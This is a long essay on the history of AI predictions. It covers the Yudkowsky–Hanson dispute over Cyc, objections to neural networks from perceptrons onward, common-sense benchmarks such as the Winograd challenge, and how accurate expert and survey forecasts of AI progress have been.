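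Yudkowsky had written that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc. On December 1 Hanson replied in a post called "I Heart Cyc". He argued that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should seriously consider the lesson Lenat had drawn from it, that design is overrated and programs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. He knew critics often complained that Cyc represented knowledge in a form too much like logic, started from encyclopedia articles, answered questions instead of acting, kept being rebuilt, and stayed private. He thought any project of that size would attract such complaints, and that none of Cyc's choices was obviously a serious mistake.

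He then predicted that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, because no other source came close to it in size, scope and integration. In the comments he added that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Another commenter asked whether an AI would really ignore curated databases like Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, then to Google Books and the open web. Companies later trained their language models in roughly this way.

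Yudkowsky answered that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". He wrote that being able to repeat English statements is not knowledge, even if the words are turned into tokens in a tree. Cyc also had no probabilistic reasoning, no theory of decisions and no way to sense or act. He would not have feared it even if a million programmers were working on it with a computer the size of the moon. He compared Cyc with a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

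Hanson pointed out that computers already did many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. He thought researchers should develop whichever weak abilities were most likely to lead to stronger ones. He wrote that "we just don't know" whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best one to start with.

Neither of them expected Cyc to become a human-level AI soon. Hanson wrote that it gave little cause for optimism because it contained such a small fraction of common sense. They disagreed about whether Cyc's contents would help the people who eventually built one.

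### The renaming test

Yudkowsky's main argument was a test that anyone can apply to a program by replacing every English name in it with a random token (a "gensym") and seeing what the program can still do. Deep Blue would play exactly as well if the queen were named G41 in its code, because nothing in chess depends on what people call the pieces. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc would be left with some simple mathematics, perhaps including a real understanding of "four", but nothing about the real world.

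Drew McDermott had already raised the idea in a 1976 article, in which he made fun of colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the code understood something.

A knowledge base with two facts and two rules is enough to try it:

| With English names | With random tokens |
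|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | G1 R1 G2 |
| France is part of Europe | G2 R2 G3 |
| If X is the capital of Y, then X is part of Y | If X R1 Y, then X R2 Y |
| If X is part of Y and Y is part of Z, then X is part of Z | If X R2 Y and Y R2 Z, then X R2 Z |

With the English names, the inference engine applies the first rule to conclude that Paris is part of France, and then the second to conclude that Paris is part of Europe. With the tokens, it follows the same steps to derive G1 R2 G2 and then G1 R2 G3, because it never used the English meanings of the names.

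But someone who sees only the right-hand column can't tell that it is about Paris. G1 could equally be the keystone of an arch that is part of a bridge. The statements would still be true, and the engine would correctly infer that the keystone is part of the bridge. The program seemed to know about cities only because people read the names and added what they already knew, and the test is a good protection against that illusion.

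The strict form of the test does not show that Cyc had no knowledge at all, because people and language models would fail it too. Hanson objected that if someone replaced every word he spoke or heard with a random one, he would be unable to hold a conversation, although he would know as much as before. Language models already receive words and parts of words as arbitrary numbers. A model would learn just as well if a developer shuffled those numbers before training, but shuffling them afterwards would make even a model that could explain photosynthesis and plan a wedding produce nonsense.

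A milder and more useful form of the test is to count how many different things the renamed statements could be about. Four statements fit almost anything. Each additional one, such as that G1 lies on a river or that its people speak a language related to Latin, rules out some alternatives, and enough statements may leave only one possibility. In 2017 researchers at Facebook showed that this can work on a large scale. They matched English words to their French equivalents without a dictionary, by lining up the patterns in how each language's words occur together.

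On this view, Cyc's problem was that it had too few connections. Pratt had found that Cyc classed bread as a food but did not rule out its being a drink, and that nothing in it linked hunger to starvation. If those tokens had been renamed, nobody could have worked out what they stood for. But Lenat would have agreed that Cyc needed many more connections, and he was paying people to add them. Yudkowsky's test does not establish his much stronger claim that nobody could get knowledge into a computer in this way "at all".

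### Scoring the debate

Hanson made some concessions after he and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011. He wrote that Cyc had a great deal of content but still did not learn fast. He thought it might need more, or "perhaps Lenat sought the wrong content or format". The guess about format was a good one, because the systems that succeeded stored their knowledge as numbers rather than logic. But he still did not say how much content he would have expected Cyc to need before it learned fast.

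Hanson's prediction about importing Cyc's knowledge failed. The companies that built the leading language models did not depend on that knowledge, because they had a far larger source in the text people had already written. Hanson had assumed that logic would be easier for machines to use than English, but English turned out to be easier for large-scale learning.

In 2023 a member of LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, scored the debate. To avoid picking convenient examples, the reviewer used only the debate book and counted only predictions on which the following 15 years had provided strong evidence. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky the point for Cyc, and gave Hanson the points for the importance of computing power and for how easily AI systems can share improvements. Overall the reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, but thought a reader who weighted the topics differently could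 reasonably call it anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

Yudkowsky had considered finding the right algorithms more important than adding computing power, while the reviewer argued that modern neural networks became successful when people applied old methods with far more computing power. Yudkowsky had also expected the contents of one AI's mind to be of little use to an AI with a different design. The reviewer replied that developers routinely adapt a network trained for one job to another, and can sometimes merge two networks just by averaging the numbers inside them.

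Many commenters scored these points differently. Some would have given Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because developers usually train a new model from scratch and throw the old one away. They added that averaging two networks works only if both had the same start in training. On computing power, one commenter argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from papers on today's algorithms than from today's chips. Another noted that a decent language model can run on a laptop, and someone replied that the small models were much less capable than the large ones.

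One commenter thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc revealed a deeper mistake, the belief that intelligence required custom engineering for one skill after another. Someone who believed that should not have expected neural networks to work at all, so the commenter thought Hanson should lose more than one point over Cyc. Another commenter would have given him credit for seeing that human content was important, because the most useful AI systems relied so heavily on imitating people. Both comments are reasonable, since Hanson backed the wrong project but was right about the need it was meant to meet.

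Hanson's forecast about importing Cyc's knowledge was clear enough to fail, and few people now dispute that it did. A commenter who looked back on the disagreement suggested that a prediction may have been astrology all along if people are still seriously arguing about whether it came true after its time is up, which is too harsh on the Cyc dispute.

Yudkowsky posted a list of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, many of which looked bad. Hanson commented during the debate that scoring a forecaster properly requires a probability for each prediction and someone else's forecasts of the same things for comparison. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had given a probability for anything about Cyc.

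Yudkowsky's prediction that Cyc would not become a general AI would not have looked remarkable beside other people's forecasts. By December 2008, Cyc was 24 years old and had missed most of its target dates. Pratt's findings had been available for more than a decade, and the Halo results for four years. Anyone could have made the same prediction by then, and even Hanson, who defended Cyc, did not expect it to become a general AI any time soon. The prediction would have been much more impressive in 1984, when the project began.

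Yudkowsky's reasons were only partly right. He was right that typing in statements one by one would not produce a mind. But he also listed sensing and acting among the things Cyc lacked, and language models learned a lot of common sense from text before they could do either. They learned it by predicting English statements, which is close to the repetition he had said was not knowledge.

Yudkowsky's skepticism was not very selective either. A commenter who thought he had the better of the debate still counted his dismissal of large, simple neural networks among his major mistakes. Someone who had followed his advice in 2008 would have avoided both Cyc and the approach that worked. His being right about Cyc is therefore only a small reason to trust his other forecasts about AI. Hanson's being wrong about it is a somewhat better reason to doubt Hanson's other forecasts, because he had a specific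 theory of where machines would get their knowledge, and that theory turned out to be wrong.

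## Neural networks, which critics also expected to fail

Yudkowsky was one of many well-informed people who expected large neural networks to fail. Critics had been predicting this since the 1960s, some as confidently as Dreyfus had dismissed symbolic AI. Because neural networks succeeded, they are a useful control for the predictions about Cyc. An observer could learn very little from experts' certainty that hand-coding would fail if experts were just as certain that neural networks would fail.

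### What perceptrons could not do

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed perceptrons, simple neural networks that learned to recognize patterns. A perceptron applies many small tests to an image, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. Its output is yes if the total is above a threshold, and it learns by changing the weights after mistakes.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that if each test covers only a small area, no choice of weights lets a perceptron tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone would join the pieces, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. Suppose the threshold is zero and the original figure scores −5. Each change alone must raise the score above zero, say by 8 points for the left end and 7 for the right. No test covers both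 ends, so the two changes together add 15 points. The score is then 10, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

The smallest problem of this kind is "exclusive or", where the network must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. An extra layer of units solves it. One unit turns on if at least one input is on, another turns on only if both are, and the output is the first unit minus the second. But nobody in 1969 had a good way to train networks with extra layers. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons in this way would be sterile, and they called testing that judgment an important research problem. Their theorems were correct, but they had no proof of this judgment, and it was wrong.

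They also gave two broader reasons for doubt. Making perceptrons larger or running them for longer usually hadn't helped much with harder tasks. They also believed that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They thought this applied to people too, because brains and cultures are already highly structured. Lenat later used a similar argument to justify Cyc, although he thought the missing structure was mainly knowledge.

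Many histories blame Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* for the collapse of research on neural networks. Papert later admitted that there was some hostility behind the book, but pointed out that more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, quotes Minsky complaining in 1994 that people often cited the book but never read it. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword, Perceptrons*, thought it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that network researchers had missed, and were probably still missing.

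### The second dismissal

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. The program compares the network's answer with the right one, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection slightly. With this method, a small network could now learn exclusive or.

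Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, criticized the network for needing 2,232 training steps to learn a rule that covers four cases. He objected that all the new demonstrations were toy-sized and that nobody had a theory showing they would still work at a realistic size. He thought networks "scale very badly". He also rejected the popular explanation that faster computers had revived the field, since the demonstrations could have run in 1970, and credited intellectual fashion instead. He and Minsky raised the same objection about scale in an epilogue to a new edition of their book.

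Papert was right about the demonstrations and right to ask for a theory. But twenty years earlier he had criticized Dreyfus for judging AI by the "puny machines" of its first decade, and now he was judging networks in much the same way. Other experts agreed. Tomaso Poggio, a leading vision researcher at MIT, said in 1988 that networks had not solved the big problems of vision or speech, and that there was a good possibility they would "go the way of perceptrons".

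Large networks first beat other methods in vision and speech. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a network with 60 million connections on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. On the main public test of object recognition, it got about 15 percent of images wrong, compared with 26 percent for the best rival. For more than a decade afterward, researchers kept getting better results from larger networks and more data, although they still had no complete theory of why.

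### Could a network think in sentences?

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection, which did not depend on size. They argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic system has this ability automatically, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts. But someone could build a network that represents one thought and not the other, so the theory of networks does not explain why people can always think both.

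They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, as a brain presumably does, so they did not rule out that a network could think. But they held that the interesting theory would then be about the symbols. In their view, the arguments for symbols had "substantially put to rest" the question about thirty years earlier.

Experiments supported the critics for a long time. *Systematicity* reports that two common types of network generalized less systematically than people, though a third type, designed to handle relations, overcame the problem. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught a network to obey commands such as "walk twice", but taught it "jump" only as a one-word command. It almost always failed at "jump twice". Five years later they trained a newer kind of network on a long series of small invented languages, and it generalized about as systematically as people.

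Large language models easily tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", though nobody built grammatical rules into them. But some gaps remained. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument explains well why such a failure is possible. But it was a poor guide to which research would succeed, because it gave readers no reason to expect that ordinary training on text would produce so much systematic behavior.

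Language models may, to some extent, have learned to implement symbols internally. That would not support Cyc's approach, because the models would have learned the symbols rather than being given them by hand.

### Lenat and Marcus

The success of language models also counted against Lenat's view that a program has to know a lot before it can learn a lot. He still thought that their lack of explicit knowledge caused visible mistakes. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when asked whether Romeo dies in the play, said there was no way to know. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe and whether skateboard wheels work as well if they aren't round. They thought language models made these mistakes because they understood too little about how the world works. The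 best models now rarely make mistakes this simple, and their developers did not fix them by entering the missing facts by hand.

Marcus made the most persistent case against relying on neural networks. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018) listed ten problems, including that networks need enormous amounts of data, transfer poorly to new situations, and struggle with inferences that go beyond what a text states. He thought general AI would also need other methods, including symbolic ones, but he did not want researchers to abandon networks. His March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued that making networks bigger would not produce real comprehension. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4 less than four months after that.

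Marcus was right that language models would keep making things up. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. But his claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall" was about progress, which then sped up.

He made a much better prediction in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would be unable to do by 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things:

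- follow a film and explain what is happening in it
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in ordinary language
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

By late 2026 AI systems were close to passing the test on proofs, and arguably the one on novels, but not the one on cooking. Whether they were close on films and code depends on how strictly one reads those tests. Even very good programmers, for example, rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug. Musk never took the bet, but these predictions can at least be proved wrong.

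### A test of common sense

Common sense was Cyc's own target, so a test of it is a fair way to compare the two approaches. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one in 2010, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each problem comes from a pair of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

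The program has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the design was supposed to prevent cheating. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A trick such as always picking the nearest noun works for one sentence and fails for the other, so it scores 50 percent on average. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from word associations. This excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

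Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, could manage about three an hour.

| Date | Best score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 pronoun problems, mostly from books, in the only public contest |
| 2018 | 57.1% | Original Winograd sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of the original sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | The same 273 sentences |
| People | About 95% | Winograd sentences |

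*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes the 57.1 percent as the first score better than chance on the original sentences. The two highest-scoring systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on pronoun problems.

Most of the six entries in the 2016 contest used hand-written knowledge, but their builders had put in only what the published examples required, and these systems did no better than chance on new problems. Cycorp never published a score for Cyc.

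The creators of the test did not accept that the models had common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would only inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques", and by 2022 Davis and his co-authors, who included Marcus, agreed with him. Some of the sentences broke the rule about associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

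Other researchers had found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57 percent on average, so word associations alone could explain the result from 2018. They can't explain a score of 90.1 percent, or 246 correct answers, because the model must have got at least 209 of the other 236 sentences right, which is 89 percent.

The models may also have seen some of the sentences during training. Scoring each sentence separately is lenient, because a program that guesses has a 50 percent chance of getting one sentence right but only a 25 percent chance of getting both sentences in a pair right. When researchers corrected for several such problems, the scores of models at the time fell significantly. Even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick the right explanation for it.

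So the 2019 scores showed less common sense than Levesque had hoped. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues still listed common-sense reasoning as a major challenge for AI, which was reasonable at the time. That view is much harder to defend now, because people constantly ask models unexpected questions about everyday life and usually get sensible answers and explanations. These exchanges provide broader evidence than any list of 273 sentences could.

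### Newer tests and mathematics

Later tests were meant to be harder to pass from memory. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard software and 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap suggests that the software people write around a model still makes a big difference, but the standard score alone refutes any claim that such models could not learn an unfamiliar task.

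Progress in mathematics is even more striking, because critics expected networks to be worst at long chains of exact reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. In December Anthropic posted a short paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

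Physical common sense is further behind. In a November test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid robot.

### Proof checkers and the critics' best reply

Critics can answer that many of these systems are no longer only neural networks. Models run code, search databases and send their proofs to checking programs, and these tools manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Marcus had been recommending such hybrids for years.

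Proof checkers are the best example. A model writes a proof in the language of a checker such as Lean, which tests whether every step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. If a step fails, Lean reports the error and the model can try again. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean, about 45 percent of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake checkers are good at catching.

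Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, combines a hand-written deduction engine with a language model. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. It often got stuck because the proof needed an extra point or line that was not in the diagram. It solved 18 problems when hand-written rules added these, and 25 when the language model suggested them. The deduction engine was useful, but learned suggestions worked better than hand-written ones.

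Good reasoning is possible without a checker, however. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary English. Checkers are useful mainly because they let people trust a proof without following every step.

The critics were therefore right that explicit symbols would remain valuable, but this doesn't support the hypothesis behind Cyc. A proof checker needs a small set of logical rules and no facts about trophies or suitcases. Lenat and Marcus proposed a hybrid in which Cyc would supply the model with reliable common-sense knowledge as well as logic. AI companies adopted the logic but got the common sense from training.

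Lean does have one large hand-written knowledge base, its main library Mathlib, to which volunteers have added more than 200,000 theorems. In some ways Mathlib is what Lenat wanted Cyc to be, since outsiders extend it and can build on earlier theorems, which makes new ones easier to add. But mathematicians had already stated their definitions exactly, and Lean can reject a false proof automatically. Everyday knowledge, such as what makes a suitable birthday present, has no exact definitions and no program that can check it.

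### Did anyone expect both outcomes?

Full credit would go to anyone who had expected before 2012, for roughly the right reasons, that hand-coding would fail and learning would succeed, though only a few people came close.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need a program of about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years. That comes to 3,000 person-years, not far from the 2,000 that Cyc eventually took. Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. But he was choosing a research strategy, and did not predict that writing the program by hand would fail.

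Hinton and other network researchers did expect both outcomes, mainly because the brain is a network that learns. They deserve credit for persisting through decades of skepticism. But their opinion was weaker evidence for an outside observer than it now seems, because supporters of any approach tend to expect it to succeed.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued from computing power. In a 1998 article, he estimated how much a computer would need to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

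1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. In 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion calculations per second. A calculation is not quite the same as an instruction, and extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain is very rough, but few forecasts in AI have been as accurate.

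Moravec's argument also explained why every approach to AI had disappointed so far. For decades most AI researchers had worked with about a million instructions per second, which by his reckoning was a thousandth of what it would take to match even a retina. But the argument gave no reason to prefer networks to Cyc, because faster computers help both. Hanson also stressed computing power, and he still admired Cyc.

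Moravec had a separate reason to doubt hand-written common sense. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he pointed out that it was easy to give computers adult skills such as checkers but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He thought this was because perception and movement had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for very little time. He expected common sense to come from robots that learned to cope with the world, and then to be joined with reasoning programs. He was right that the reasoning programs would not supply common sense themselves, but language models learned it from text, and they were proving theorems while robots still struggled with housework.

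The closest prediction came from the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009). They argued that formal descriptions of the world's concepts took a lot of work to write, and that people would never agree on many of them. The web already contained enormous amounts of ordinary text, and in speech recognition and translation, simple models with a lot of data had beaten elaborate ones with less. They advised researchers to choose methods that could learn from unlabeled text, which is how language models get most of their training. They did not say that the methods should be neural networks or that general AI would follow. They also had the advantage of writing 25 years after Lenat started Cyc, when statistical methods had already won in both fields.

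## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Most people who have made predictions about AI named a year for human-level AI and said little about how anyone would build it. Researchers have collected many of these dates and scored some of them. Judgments about methods matter more for a case like Cyc, but there are far fewer of them to score. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made one in 2009, when they recommended a method without giving any dates.

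### Ninety-five dates

The best-known collection of AI predictions comes from the Singularity Institute, an AI research organization. Its researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year. Some people had predicted only partial AI or only superhuman AI, and he used their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century", which could mean either a range or a deadline.

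Predicted dates for AI's arrival commonly differed by fifty years, so many of them must be far off. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were in that range. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

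Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why experts might do badly. People learn to judge accurately when they make many similar judgments and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. They also distinguished work that takes only effort, which they called "grind", from work that needs a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. Armstrong and Sotala noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

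Lenat's plan for Cyc called for entering ten million assertions, which was mostly tedious labor, and his staff eventually did it, about twenty years late. The plan also called for getting a machine to learn from ordinary English. That required new ideas, and scheduling when those would come was little better than guessing.

### The mislabeled column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, explained that Armstrong and Sotala's widely repeated finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's came from a misread spreadsheet. The public version had no column for who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column was one of eight that recorded how people had arrived at their dates, and the others included causal models and philosophical arguments. "Expert authority" apparently meant that an expert had given an opinion without reasons, or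 that someone else had relied on experts.

The numbers supported Grace's explanation. 62 predictions had this label and 33 did not, which matched the counts for supposed experts and non-experts. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

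The finding is therefore unsupported. They had mostly compared people who gave reasons with people who didn't, and even that comparison means little, because the same forecaster might give reasons on one occasion and not on another.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by who made each prediction. "AGI researchers" are those who work directly on general AI.

| Group | Share of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
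|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table does not show which group is more accurate. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated the effect of this selection at around two decades, and the effect of people being readier to publish early dates at less than one decade. The correction removed one reason to think experts knew no more than anyone else, but it is not evidence that they knew more. The wide disagreement and the lack of feedback remain good reasons for doubt.

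### Few forecasts from Cyc's early years

The collection also contains very few predictions from around the time Lenat began Cyc. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined 65 individual predictions from it and found only three published between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one, all by extrapolating computing power. Muehlhauser thought researchers had become cautious after the failed promises of Simon, Minsky and others, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was about useful expert systems, not human-level AI.

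About 70 percent of the 65 predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on a website created by the institute that paid for the search. People with other contacts might have found quite different predictions.

Some quotations of early forecasts are also unreliable. In 1970 Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald". The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts are safer to quote because he published them himself. In 1962 he guessed that machines would design better machines and set off an explosion of progress by 1978. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

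In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later still. No such machine existed by 2022, so nearly three in five were too early. But the largest group was right, which is surprising given the period's famous promises that such machines would come soon.

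The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of came in 2005. In 2006, the organizers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 percent said it would never happen.

### Large surveys since 2012

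More recent surveys have asked for probabilities. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. AI Impacts later ran much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 738 researchers answered in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

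| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 |

The forecast date in the surveys hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. None of these forecasts can be scored yet, but such a large revision suggests that many researchers thought the 2022 date had been too late.

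The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every job. Since a job consists of tasks, the dates should be close. In 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. It also mattered whether people chose a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. Choosing a year put the even-odds date for all tasks 17 years away, and choosing a probability put it 34 years away. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends how the surveys were run but says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

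Researchers may still be better at nearer, more specific questions. Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey, such as writing good Python code and folding laundry. The experts had expected about nine of them to be feasible by early 2023, and by his judgment ten were. He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29).

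That is good evidence that they judged the overall pace well. Levermore also thought they had some idea which areas would move fastest, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random raised the score to 0.31. But nine out of 32 is 28 percent, and someone who gave every milestone a 28 percent chance would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22.

The experts' opinions about particular milestones improved the score very little, though Levermore's way of rounding their probabilities counted somewhat against them. Milestones in text and code came sooner than the experts expected, and those in games and robotics came later.

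Progress in mathematics has since come much sooner than experts forecast. In 2016, they gave machines a 10 percent chance of generating and proving top theorems within ten years, and a 50 percent chance within fifty. Ten years later, AI systems were settling problems that had been open for decades, although people still chose most of the problems.

### From too early to too late

The clearest evidence that forecasts put AI progress too late comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

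| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because they expected faster progress in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected devices that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tons in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's members typically beat a simple formula that extended the current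 trend.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have done well since. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI, predicted the best scores AI would reach on five tests by the end of that year. Half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

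| Test | Score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

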